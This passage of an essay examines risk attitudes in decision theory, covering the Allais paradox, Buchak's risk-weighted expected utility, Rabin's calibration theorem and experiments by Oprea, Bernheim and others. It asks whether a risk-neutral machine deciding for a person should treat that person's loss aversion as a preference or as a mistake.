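*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) lists the argument from long-run results alongside the argument from axioms. The running gamble illustrates the long-run argument. A single toss has an even chance of losing $100. Over 100 tosses, the average total gain is $2,500, and the chance of an overall loss is just under 2%. Someone who refuses every toss will almost certainly end up poorer than someone who accepts them all.

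But not every agent gets a long run. A player with only $100 has an even chance of losing it all on the first toss and having to stop. Someone who receives one offer of a million dollars in a lifetime can't count on later offers to make up for a loss. The argument also concerns amounts that add up, such as money, so it supports maximising average money over many small bets more directly than it supports maximising utility in every choice. Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that it has more force when one system makes thousands of similar choices, but she also points out that philosophers dispute whether a rational agent must be risk-neutral.

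### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people break independence. The amounts vary between tellings. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, uses these:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Large chance of winning | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Small chance of winning | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

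Most people choose the certain million over the gamble, but also choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Their reasons sound sensible. In the first choice, the gamble brings a risk of winning nothing. In the second, both options will probably pay nothing, so giving up one percentage point of probability for a prize five times as big seems worthwhile.

No utilities can make both of these choices best. Let nothing have a utility of 0 and $1 million a utility of 1, since the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, and let $5 million have a utility of x. Someone who prefers the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million must have

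0.10x > 0.11, so x > 1.1

Someone who prefers the certain million to the gamble must have

1 > 0.89 + 0.10x, so x < 1.1

The two conditions contradict each other. In both rows of the table, choosing the riskier option over the safer one means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. The remaining 89% chance has the same outcome for both options in a row, $1 million in the top row and nothing in the bottom row. Under independence, this shared outcome should not affect the choice.

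A risk-neutral machine takes the riskier option in both rows because that option has the higher average payoff, $1.39 million against $1 million in the first row and $500,000 against $110,000 in the second. It therefore differs from most people only in turning down the certain $1 million. If independence is a requirement of rationality, the people who make the typical pair of choices have made a mistake somewhere and the machine has not. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, notes that a normative theory may be no worse for failing to match what people do.

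One can also reconcile the typical choices with expected utility theory by describing the outcomes in more detail. This is one of three responses listed in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, along with calling the choices irrational and rejecting expected utility theory. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than getting nothing in a lottery one expected to lose. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears. But without some limit on such descriptions, one could excuse any pattern of choices. Gustafsson's limit is to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. That doesn't settle the matter, because people who sympathise with the Allais choices may think it rational to mind the regret.

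### Buchak's alternative

Lara Buchak, a philosopher, defends the typical choices without redescribing anything. She thinks expected utility theory fails to distinguish two reasons for avoiding risk. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, so she prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $100. Bob would get as much from the second $50 as from the first, but he makes the same choice because he would rather be sure of getting something than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can represent Bob only as if he cared less about the second $50.

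In Buchak's view, an agent has to settle three things: how much it values each outcome, how likely each outcome is, and how far it will accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, has a separate function r for this last attitude. Arrange the outcomes of a gamble from the worst, x₁, to the best. The value of the gamble is then

REU(G) = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

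Here p₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or better, p₃ is the probability of getting x₃ or better, and so on. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. The function r runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, and the agent is cautious. With r(p) = p² and a straight-line utility for money, an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $25 to the agent.

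The same function permits the Allais choices. Take utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million:

| Option | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 89% $1 million, 10% $5 million, 1% nothing | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

The certain $1 million ranks narrowly above the riskier option, and the 10% chance of $5 million ranks above the 11% chance of $1 million. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose the riskier option both times.

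The theory permits an agent to refuse the running gamble even without loss aversion. If utility is linear over these amounts, the gamble scores −100 + 250 × r(½), so the agent refuses whenever r(½) is below 0.4. If r(p) = p², for example, the score is −37.5. By this standard, a machine that accepts the gamble on behalf of such a person uses the wrong attitude to risk for them, even if its probabilities and arithmetic are correct.

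Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two coin tosses with payoffs in units of utility. One wins 10 or loses 1. The other wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so an expected utility maximiser is indifferent between them, but almost everyone would see a difference. Buchak claims that rationality doesn't dictate how much that difference should matter, just as it doesn't dictate what to value. Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the economist John Quiggin had proposed Buchak's formula in 1982 as a description of how people choose, and that Buchak turned it into a standard for how they may choose.

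### Objections to risk-weighted utility

An agent that breaks independence can still become a money pump. Suppose the cautious agent in the table above has a guaranteed $1 million. A dealer will spin a wheel that has an 11% chance of landing on red. If it lands on red, he will offer to exchange the million for a ticket with a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The ticket scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the agent would accept. Before the spin, waiting therefore gives the agent an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, which scores 0.9901.

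The dealer now offers to go away for $5,000. If utility rises in a straight line up to $1 million, the remaining $995,000 scores 0.995, so the agent pays. It could have kept the whole million by refusing the dealer's ticket. A resolute agent would avoid the fee, so the force of this example depends on the earlier dispute about sticking to plans. Gustafsson gives a more general version of this argument against the Allais choices, which doesn't depend on how the agent ranks the ticket and the million.

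Another difficulty is that a gamble's score depends on the other risks the agent faces. Suppose the same agent is waiting for an unrelated coin toss that will add either 10 or nothing to its utility. The certain million then scores 3.5 and the gamble scores 3.54, so the agent takes the gamble and the Allais pattern disappears. The certain million no longer guarantees a good result, because so much now depends on the toss. Real people always face other risks, including illness and unemployment, so it is unclear whether the theory still permits the typical choices once the calculation includes them. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, and to James Joyce, on how her theory handles the Allais choices and sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

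These objections make risk-weighted utility hard to use as a precise standard, because the answer depends on where the calculation stops. They are weaker evidence that Bob is irrational. People who already accept independence will see the dealer's $5,000 as proof of a mistake, but anyone who doesn't accept it can reply that the loss is a reason to plan ahead.

### Why prospect theory is rarely a standard

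Prospect theory also accommodates the Allais choices, but few people defend it as a standard for good choices, since it can rank the same two options differently only because a person counts gains and losses from a different point.

Suppose a player with $1,000 weighs losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains, and so refuses the running example's even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. In a second version, the host first collects $100, and the player gets used to having $900. The host then offers a choice between $100 for certain and an even chance of $250 or nothing. Neither option looks like a loss, so under the same simplified scoring the certain amount scores 100, the gamble scores 125, and the player gambles. Yet in both versions the safe option leaves the player with $1,000, and the gamble leaves them with $900 or $1,150.

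Anyone who used prospect theory as a standard would have to call the same gamble a bad choice in one version and a good choice in the other, or else explain which reference point is correct. The theory has no rule for picking the correct one, because it describes whichever reference point people adopt. A defender could still argue that collecting the $100 changes how the player will feel about the result. Those feelings would then justify the different choices, and the defender would need evidence about them.

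### Small bets and large bets

Expected utility theory can't plausibly explain why loss-averse people refuse small favourable bets. Under the theory, the only reason to refuse a favourable bet is that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows that if people refused small bets for this reason, they would also have to refuse absurdly good large ones. For example, an expected utility maximiser who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money.

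The proof works by following the value of a dollar up the scale of wealth. If someone refuses the bet, the 110 dollars above their current wealth are worth no more to them in total than the 100 dollars below it. On average, a dollar above is then worth at most 10/11 of a dollar below. Because extra dollars never become more valuable, the dollar at the top of this $210 range is also worth at most 10/11 of the dollar at the bottom. If the person refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar shrinks by that factor every $210. An unlimited prize is then worth at most

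210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310

times the value of one dollar at their current wealth. In the other direction, each dollar lost hurts more than the last. By this rough calculation, a loss of a little over $1,600 outweighs any prize, and Rabin's theorem brings the figure down to $1,000.

The problem arises even if people don't refuse at every level of wealth. Rabin also considers someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $125 whenever their wealth is below $100,000. At $90,000, expected utility theory requires this person to refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. Anyone who refuses the running gamble would also refuse Rabin's $125 bet, which has the same loss and a smaller prize. So under the theory, a player who refuses the running gamble whenever their wealth is below $100,000 must also refuse the $36 billion bet at $90,000.

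Hardly anyone would refuse it. A player who turns down the running gamble but would accept the $36 billion one therefore breaks the theory. The axioms don't settle which attitude has to change, because the player could become consistent by accepting the small bet or by refusing the enormous one. Accepting the small bet is obviously more sensible, but that judgment doesn't come from the axioms. They do imply that someone who wants to satisfy them and keep a reasonable attitude to large bets must be nearly risk-neutral about $100, as the machine is. Rabin's own conclusion is descriptive. He thinks that people who refuse small bets are not maximising expected utility of wealth, and that loss aversion explains their choices better.

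Buchak's theory seems to avoid the dilemma. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, an agent refuses any even bet whose prize is less than three times the loss. It refuses the running gamble at every level of wealth but would risk $600 for $36 billion. However, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, cite work by Safra and Segal showing that many theories that distort probabilities but still judge outcomes by final wealth also fail to explain caution about modest bets in a plausible way. Buchak's theory therefore probably cannot excuse every refusal of a small favourable bet.

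### Choices that are worse on nearly every theory

The clearest errors come from narrow framing, which means judging each gamble alone instead of together with the others one faces. Tversky and Kahneman devised a test with two decisions that people see side by side. Rabin and Weizsäcker's dollar version is:

- Choose between winning $240 for certain and a 25% chance of winning $1,000.
- Choose between losing $750 for certain and a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

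People tend to take the certain gain and then gamble to avoid the certain loss. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of ending up $240 ahead and a 75% chance of ending up $760 behind. The opposite choices, gambling on the gain and accepting the certain loss, give a 25% chance of ending up $250 ahead and a 75% chance of ending up $750 behind, so each result is $10 better at the same odds.

The more popular combination is stochastically dominated, which means the other combination gives at least as good a chance of reaching any target amount, and a better chance of reaching some amounts. The other combination won't necessarily turn out better every time, because the two gambles depend on separate draws. In Tversky and Kahneman's original study, 60% of participants chose the dominated combination when the stakes were small and real, and 73% chose it when they were large and imaginary.

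Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the test with 190 people in London and in a survey of a representative sample of the American public. They also gave some participants a single choice among the four combinations, with the totals added up. The survey also included a pair of decisions with a mixed gamble much like the one in the running example. People could refuse an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600, and could then gamble on losing $1,000 or nothing to avoid a certain loss of $500.

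| Test | Dominated combination, decisions shown separately | Dominated combination, totals shown |
|---|---|---|
| Original, small real stakes, laboratory | 28% | 0% |
| Original, small imaginary stakes, laboratory | 34% | not tested |
| Original, large imaginary stakes, laboratory | 54% | not tested |
| Original, large imaginary stakes, survey | 66% | 6% |
| Mixed gamble, large imaginary stakes, survey | 50% | 29% |

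The drop when people saw the totals is strong evidence that most who had chosen the dominated combination didn't want it and had failed to notice that it was worse. The mixed gamble is an exception, and Rabin and Weizsäcker admit that they can't explain why so many people still chose the dominated combination there. The rate with small real stakes is also well below Tversky and Kahneman's 60%, so we can't say that most people always make this mistake. Participants who answered three mathematical questions correctly chose dominated combinations only slightly less often than the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant.

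The error doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose a person would give up $10 on average to avoid a risk among gains, but nothing to avoid a risk of the same size among losses. Someone can then offer that person both decisions, with safety costing more among gains than among losses, and they will choose it only among gains. Reversing both choices would leave them with the same risk and more money. Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that such a pair of decisions exists for anyone who judges gambles separately, unless the amount they would give up to avoid a given risk stays the same when every outcome rises or falls by a fixed sum. A risk-neutral machine meets that condition because it would never give up anything to avoid a risk.

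The machine chooses the 25% chance of $1,000, which is worth $250 on average, and rates the two loss options equally, because each loses $750 on average. Whichever loss option it picks, it avoids the dominated combination, so its departure from the majority here corrects a human error. A system trained to match people's answers to each decision separately would learn to choose the certain gain and the gamble on the loss, and so would reproduce the error.

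Rabin and Weizsäcker know of no theory that would favour the dominated combination when the agent considers both decisions together. Some economists have argued that judging risks separately can be reasonable when results arrive at different times, because each gain or loss is then a separate piece of good or bad news. That argument doesn't apply to these choices, since the results arrive at the same time. The experiments don't show how much people lose this way in everyday life, where the options are seldom arranged to expose the problem.

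### Which violations count as errors

Violating stochastic dominance is a good criterion for calling a choice an error because decision theories that differ on almost everything else rule it out. Expected utility maximisers never choose a dominated gamble, and neither do agents who follow Buchak's theory with a strictly rising r. Easwaran cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney's suggestion that respecting stochastic dominance may be the only property all reasonable decision theories share. A person who picks a dominated combination gets less of what they want by any of these theories, so an automated system would not have to copy the choice to respect their attitude to risk.

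Circular preferences are nearly as hard to defend. Any theory that gives each option a fixed score, as both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory do, rules them out. The money pump against them also needs fewer assumptions than other money pumps. Preferences that change with an irrelevant feature of the presentation, such as the order of the options, are similarly hard to defend. Option order affected the conversational language models' choices.

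A violation of independence is harder to call an error. The Allais choices violate it, but people can give reasons for them that still hold once the options are clear, and the main arguments against these choices assume something that their defenders can reject. Whether people stand by such choices after seeing the conflict is an empirical question. It is also open to dispute whether gaps in an agent's ranking, or an absolute refusal to risk death for a small benefit, are errors. So when a machine gives up a person's certain million for a gamble with a higher average payoff, the Allais contradiction isn't enough to show that the machine has corrected a mistake. The person, like Bob, may want to be sure of the money.

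## Is human loss aversion a preference or a mistake?

Suppose a player refuses the running gamble, but a machine deciding for them accepts it. If the player refused because they misjudged what the gamble was worth, the machine has probably made the better choice. If they understood the gamble and simply preferred not to risk $100, the machine has overridden their preference. The refusal looks the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell a mistake from a preference.

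### Gambles with the risk removed

One approach is to remove the risk from a gamble and see whether people still avoid it. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, described each gamble as 100 boxes with money inside. In the lottery version, the experimenter opens one box at random and pays out what it contains. In the riskless version, called a mirror, the experimenter opens all 100 boxes, adds up the money and pays one hundredth of the total. If 90 boxes contain $25 and 10 contain nothing, the lottery has a 90% chance of paying $25, while the mirror always pays $22.50.

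A mirror of the gamble in the running example has $150 in 50 boxes and −$100 in the other 50, and always pays their average, $25. A person can have good reasons to refuse the lottery, but refusing the mirror means turning down a certain $25. No attitude to risk can justify that, so valuing the mirror at anything other than $25 has to be a mistake.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and 12 mirrors, with the order of the two sets chosen at random. To measure loss aversion, Oprea offered a choice between $0 and a set of boxes, half of which contained a loss of $10 or $15. The gain in the other half rose in steps of $2. Someone who refuses when the gain is $16 and the loss is $10, but accepts at $18, has a λ of about 1.7 (the midpoint, $17, divided by $10). In the mirror version, the same answers mean turning down a guaranteed $3, the average of $16 and −$10.

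For lotteries, Oprea found λ between 1.5 and nearly 2, in line with many earlier studies. Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Participants also undervalued likely gains and overvalued unlikely ones, and did the reverse for losses. This pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries.

People who showed these patterns more strongly in mirrors also tended to show them more strongly in lotteries (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors. The patterns were stronger among people who decided quickly, gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions, or did badly on a test of reflective thinking. Difficult arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea suspects that people avoid the effort of thinking the problem through and guess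 a rough value instead.

Oprea concludes that loss aversion and distorted probabilities are largely mistakes people make when something is hard to value, and that policymakers should not treat them as part of what people want. If he is right, the loss aversion that a machine lacks is mostly human error. But he does not claim that people have no real dislike of losses. When he repeated the experiment with university students and stakes five times as high, loss aversion was only 54% as strong in mirrors, which carry no risk, as in lotteries. Almost half of the students' loss aversion therefore appeared only when there was a real risk. That part could be a preference, or risk could make the problem harder and cause more mistakes.

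### Did participants think the mirrors were lotteries?

Oprea's argument fails if participants mistook the mirrors for lotteries. They would then have applied their ordinary attitude to risk to a task that involved no risk, so their answers would not show that this attitude is a mistake.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu looked for this confusion in the comprehension questions Oprea had asked. The questions concerned 50 boxes with $16 and 50 with nothing. A lottery made from these boxes has a 50% chance of paying $16, while the mirror always pays $8. They found that 75% of participants got at least one question wrong. The other 25% largely valued the mirrors correctly, but still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On this reading, the caution that people who understood the task showed in lotteries may well be a real preference.

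Oprea disputes this in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*. The questions were meant to teach participants the rules, so participants could try as often as they liked and had to correct each wrong answer before moving on. The share who made an error on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Only 10% answered as if the mirror were a lottery on every mirror question that could reveal this confusion. People who made more errors also departed further from average payoffs in lotteries, where this confusion could not be the cause. Oprea therefore thinks the errors mostly reflect a lack of effort.

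He also objects that Banki and his co-authors used medians. Among participants who made no errors, the median valuation of most mirrors was correct, but the mean was still off in the direction prospect theory predicts. The correlation between valuations of mirrors and lotteries also remained about as strong. Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] “Complexity” 2* answers that the question is how many people make the mistake, which a mean can hide. If one person paid $1,000 for a mirror and everyone else valued it correctly, the mean would still be wrong. Simonsohn also points out that in the task with a $10 loss, the exact value was not among the available answers.

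Simonsohn has the better argument about means, because a mean distorted by a minority is poor evidence that most people's loss aversion is a mistake. But the medians don't rule out that some people make the same mistake in both tasks, and the correlation suggests that some do.

Careless answers could also explain part of the pattern. Possible values for the mirror worth $22.50 range from $0 to $25, so there is much more room to guess too low than too high, and the reverse is true for a mirror worth $2.50. Random guessing therefore makes people seem to undervalue likely gains and overvalue unlikely ones. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports that 55% of subjects gave 90 boxes of $25 a lower value than 10 such boxes, which is hard to explain except by carelessness or confusion. Subjects who avoided this error valued mirrors much closer to their true worth. Oprea agrees that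 noisy guessing may explain his results, but considers it one of the shortcuts he set out to study, while his critics call it measurement error.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show loss aversion without risk, but thinks this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the theory as a guide to rational choice, and wrote in 1979 that the departures from expected utility theory that it describes lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also derived the theory from general features of perception, such as sensitivity to changes in brightness or temperature, so they would have expected similar patterns in riskless choices.

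Part of the dispute is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it for a ranking that should count towards a person's welfare, whereas economists usually mean whatever ranking a person's choices reveal. In the usual sense, loss aversion can be both a preference and a mistake. Oprea's sense matters more for a machine that decides on someone's behalf, because the question is whether it should respect a refusal that comes from loss aversion. Wakker favours correcting for biases like loss aversion before judging welfare, an approach called preference purification. But Kahneman and Tversky's opinion that loss aversion is irrational doesn't show that loss-averse people would agree.

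### Three ways to look for mistakes

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) tested the methods in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if a helper who had the same information and aims as the person, but calculated perfectly, would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut can be sensible for someone who wants to save effort, even if a helper could do better.

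A choice can be improved if the person misunderstood the options or failed to find the best one, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence can ever show that someone has the wrong aim. If people drink too much soda because they don't know the health risks, we can point to the facts they are missing. We can't do that for someone who knows all the consequences and still thinks the soda is worth it. Likewise, if a player fully understands the running gamble and still minds the possible loss too much to accept it, evidence can't prove them wrong.

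In the main experiment, 999 people made 20 choices each. Some were between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average payoff, so for an even chance of $30 it was $16 or $14. A risk-neutral person would take the sure amount half the time. When participants had to write down each option's chances and payments before choosing, they took it 74% of the time.

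In other choices, both chances were a fifth as large, so participants chose between a 20% chance of $16 and a 10% chance of $30. They picked the safer option 15 percentage points less often in these choices. This pattern, called the common ratio effect, violates the independence axiom.

Bernheim and colleagues used three methods to judge whether the caution and the common ratio effect were improvable:

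- Checking understanding: participants filled in a table with the chance and payment for each colour of ticket in the gamble. A wrong table marked the choice as improvable.
- Asking for confidence: participants rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. A rating below 50 marked the choice as improvable.
- Matching patterns: participants also made riskless choices that looked like the gambles, much like Oprea's mirrors. A ticket might pay 0.5 × $30, or $15, whatever its colour. If people made errors in these tasks that resembled their choices between gambles, the method would treat the choices between gambles as improvable too.

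| Method | Safe choices | Common ratio effect | What the method implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking understanding | 75% with correct tables, 67% with wrong ones | 15 points with correct tables, 8 with wrong ones | Misunderstanding does not explain the caution |
| Asking for confidence | 78% when confident, 43% when not | 19 points when confident, −15 when not | Failing to be cautious is the mistake |
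| Matching patterns | 76% in gambles, 64% in riskless tasks | 17 points in gambles, 14 in riskless tasks | Caution is the mistake |

An analyst who asked people how confident they were would therefore tell a machine to be more cautious for them, while one who compared gambles with riskless tasks would tell it to be less cautious. Bernheim and colleagues then examined why the methods disagree.

The check on understanding misses many bad choices. In the riskless tasks, where one option always pays more, about a quarter of the people who chose the smaller amount had filled in their tables correctly. Some may have doubted their own arithmetic. Gambles are harder to assess than two fixed payments, so the check probably misses even more bad choices there. A correct table is therefore only weak evidence that a cautious choice reflects a real preference.

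Confidence ratings have a different problem, which is that people can feel unsure even when they have decided well. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 more people why they had felt less than fully confident. For half of the choices between gambles, the top reason was that the option they had picked was risky. A person who takes an even chance of $30 can be sure that it is the right choice and still unsure of winning. Reasons that suggest a poor decision, such as not understanding the options or using a rough shortcut, were the top reason for only 22% of these choices. When people were asked instead how certain they were that they had made their best decision, that share rose to 38%, but most low ratings still had other causes.

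Pattern matching failed mainly because participants thought the riskless tasks involved risk. Banki and his co-authors made the same criticism of Oprea's mirrors. Participants chose the seemingly safe option 71% of the time when they wrote down that a riskless option could pay different amounts, and 53% of the time when they did not. Someone who always takes the larger amount would be expected to choose it 50% of the time. In another experiment, a red box reminding people that the task involved no risk reduced the pattern in riskless tasks, but people remained just as cautious about real gambles.

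Bernheim and colleagues also ran a version closer to Oprea's, with 1,200 people, the same pictures for gambles and riskless tasks, and similar comprehension questions. As in Oprea's experiment, 75% got at least one question wrong. In the first block of tasks, those who answered every question correctly chose the sure option in 81% of gambles but the seemingly safe option in only 49% of riskless tasks, so they showed a bias toward caution only when there was risk.

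This result counts against Oprea's view that the errors show a lack of effort. If careless people used the same shortcuts everywhere, careful people should be less cautious about gambles too, but they were slightly more cautious than the rest (81% against 75%). Oprea's own participants showed the opposite. The main experiment also casts doubt on how well the training worked, because people who got the practice questions wrong were more likely to misread the tasks later, even after being corrected.

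Some of the pattern remained among people who knew that the riskless tasks had no risk. Bernheim and colleagues trace part of it to people's doubts about their own calculations. In an experiment with 375 people, when the second option was better, people chose it 84% of the time if only that option required a calculation and 93% of the time if only the worse option did. The effect was much weaker when the first option was better. Avoiding an option because one may have miscalculated is a form of caution, so it doesn't show that caution about real gambles is an error.

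Bernheim and colleagues show that confidence ratings and pattern matching can make a choice look improvable for reasons unrelated to whether a helper could improve it. Before using either to overrule someone, a designer would have to find out what the person meant by low confidence, or whether they realised that the comparison task involved no risk. Bernheim and colleagues do not conclude, however, that caution is a real preference.

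### What this implies for losses

None of these experiments tested loss aversion, because the possible payments ranged from nothing to $30 and nobody could lose money. In prospect theory, people can be cautious about gains without any loss aversion. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 and a weight of 45% on an even chance, a sure $14 has a value of 10.2 and an even chance of $30 has a value of 9.0, so the person takes the $14. This calculation doesn't use the loss-aversion parameter, λ. Loss aversion would matter only if the person already thought of the $14 as theirs and saw winning nothing as a loss.

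The problems with the methods also affect measurements of loss aversion. Someone who accepts the running gamble with a confidence of 40 may only mean that they could lose $100. Someone who mistakes its mirror for a lottery and refuses it will seem loss-averse about a certain $25. But the finding that people who understood the tasks were cautious only about real risk may not hold for losses. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with gambles that mix gains and losses, and record whether each participant recognised the riskless tasks.

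In Oprea's experiment, the average participant gave up $3.02 more in average payoff to avoid risk in even-chance lotteries when the lottery mixed gains and losses than when it did not. The difference was $3.22 in mirrors. People therefore seem to react to a negative amount even when they can't lose anything, though some may have thought they could.

Question order gives clearer evidence of error. Zeif and Yechiam found that people seem more loss-averse when losses appear in rising order than when the same bets are shuffled. People have no reason to care more about losing $6 because the previous question was about losing $5. At least some measured loss aversion must therefore come from how researchers ask, and a machine that refused bets for that reason would be copying a flaw in the experiment. The loss aversion that remains after removing such effects could be a preference, a mistake or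 both, and none of the experiments shows in what proportion.

### Do people change their choices when they see the conflict?

Another way to test whether a choice is a mistake is to show people the argument against it and let them choose again. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky did this with students who had faced choices like those of Allais. The students read an argument for following the independence axiom and an argument for breaking it. Most of those who had broken the axiom still stood by their choices, so they did not see them as mistakes.

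Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more willingness to change in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked participants which rules, including independence, they wanted their decisions to follow. Participants then chose between lotteries, saw where their choices conflicted with the rules they had picked, and could change either. Many kept the rule and changed the choice. Oprea cites this experiment, and a later one by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, as evidence that people want to follow these rules but fail to when choices are complex.

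The difference in method could explain the different results. Slovic and Tversky gave their students reasons on both sides, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already endorsed a rule when they saw that their choices conflicted with it. Independence sounds reasonable in the abstract, and people who have agreed to it may feel some pressure to be consistent. On the other hand, Slovic and Tversky's students may have found it easier to defend their first answer than to think again. Revised choices are better evidence of what people want than first choices, but the way an experimenter explains the conflict can affect the revision.

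We also learn little about loss aversion from these tests, because refusing the running gamble once doesn't break any axiom. A better test would describe the gamble in two ways, first as an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $150, and then as a choice between keeping $1,000 and taking an even chance of $900 or $1,150. If the player refuses the gamble under the first description but accepts it under the second, the experimenter could show that the two are the same and ask which answer the player wants to keep. A player who then accepts both has treated the refusal as a mistake. If they refuse both, the machine has a good reason to refuse for them.

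Rabin and Weizsäcker's experiment suggests that the result would be mixed. Showing people the totals removed most of the error when a gamble's outcomes were all gains or all losses, but much less when a gamble included both.

### Does losing feel as bad as people expect?

One defense of loss aversion is that losses hurt more than equal gains please. If losing $100 feels 1.955 times as bad as winning $100 feels good, and feelings otherwise rise in proportion to the money, the running gamble causes more pain than pleasure on average. Its score of −22.75 would then measure its effect on the player's well-being, and refusing would be sensible for anyone who cares about such feelings. Expected utility theory can allow for this by counting the feeling as part of the outcome.

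The argument depends on how losses feel when they happen, but people choose based on how they expect losses to feel. Deborah Kermer and colleagues compared the two in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006). People predicted that losing in a gambling task would affect them more than winning an equal amount. When they gambled, the losses hurt less than they had predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would explain a loss away and overestimated how much they would dwell on it.

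If a player makes the same error, their refusal rests on a false belief. Suppose the player expects a loss to weigh 1.955 times as much as an equal gain, but it actually weighs only 1.2 times as much. The gamble in the running example then scores −22.75 by the player's forecast and +15 by what the player will feel. There would be good reason for a machine with this information to accept the gamble if the player's only objection was the pain of losing. The tables that Bernheim and colleagues used would not reveal the error, because a player can know every chance and payment and still be wrong about how losing will feel. Bernheim and colleagues themselves say that expected disappointment is hard to measure.

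Larger and more lasting losses may be different, since people may well get over a lost bet quickly but suffer for a long time from a pay cut. In *Money, Well-Being, and Loss Aversion* (2013), Christopher Boyce and colleagues used surveys of income and life satisfaction in Germany and the United Kingdom to show that a fall in income affected well-being more than an equal rise, even after allowing for the fact that extra money benefits people less when they already have more. Survey data can't fully separate the loss of income from its causes, such as illness or redundancy. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that people always exaggerate how bad a loss will be.

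A player can also have reasons to refuse a bet that don't depend on how losing would feel. They may need the $100 for Friday's rent, or they may have promised someone not to gamble. A machine that corrects the player's forecast of how losing will feel would still have to account for those reasons.

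## Do the reasons for human rules of thumb apply to a machine?

People often decide by rules of thumb, such as refusing any bet that could cost them $100. A rule like this can be sensible even if it sometimes leads to a worse choice, because working out every bet takes effort. If the effort saved makes up for the worse results, a worse choice made by following the rule is, in Bernheim and colleagues' terms, improvable but not a mistake.

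In a smaller version of the running gamble, a player wins $6 or loses $4 on a fair coin flip, for an average gain of $1. A player who would pay $2 to avoid the arithmetic is better off refusing out of habit. A machine can do the arithmetic for a tiny fraction of a cent, so it would be making a mistake if it refused out of habit. Bernheim and colleagues add that a helper can save effort by deciding for several people at once, as many automated systems do.

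A defense of a human rule therefore applies to a machine only if the reason for the rule does. Reasons that concern the mind of the person deciding may no longer apply when a machine takes over, but those that concern the player's money or the people who offer the bets still do.

### Limited time to think

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, judge a rule of thumb both by its results and by how much thinking it takes. In simplified form, the value of a rule h is

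value(h) = E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

E means the average over what might happen, and u is utility. The cost covers the time and attention the rule uses, which the person could have spent on other decisions. A rule is resource-rational if no other rule that a human brain could carry out has a higher value. People don't solve this equation before each choice, since that would take more effort than it saved. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have usually found a good rule already.

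One such rule is to imagine how a choice might turn out and decide on that basis. Lieder and Griffiths describe work by Vul and colleagues on how many outcomes a person should imagine before acting. If acting takes at most three times as long as imagining, one imagined outcome is enough, though higher stakes justify more. A player who imagines a single toss of the running gamble pictures a win, and so accepts, half the time. A player who imagines 100 tosses and accepts if they make money overall will accept about 97% of the time. The extra acceptances are worth about $12 on average, which may not justify the effort of imagining 99 more tosses.

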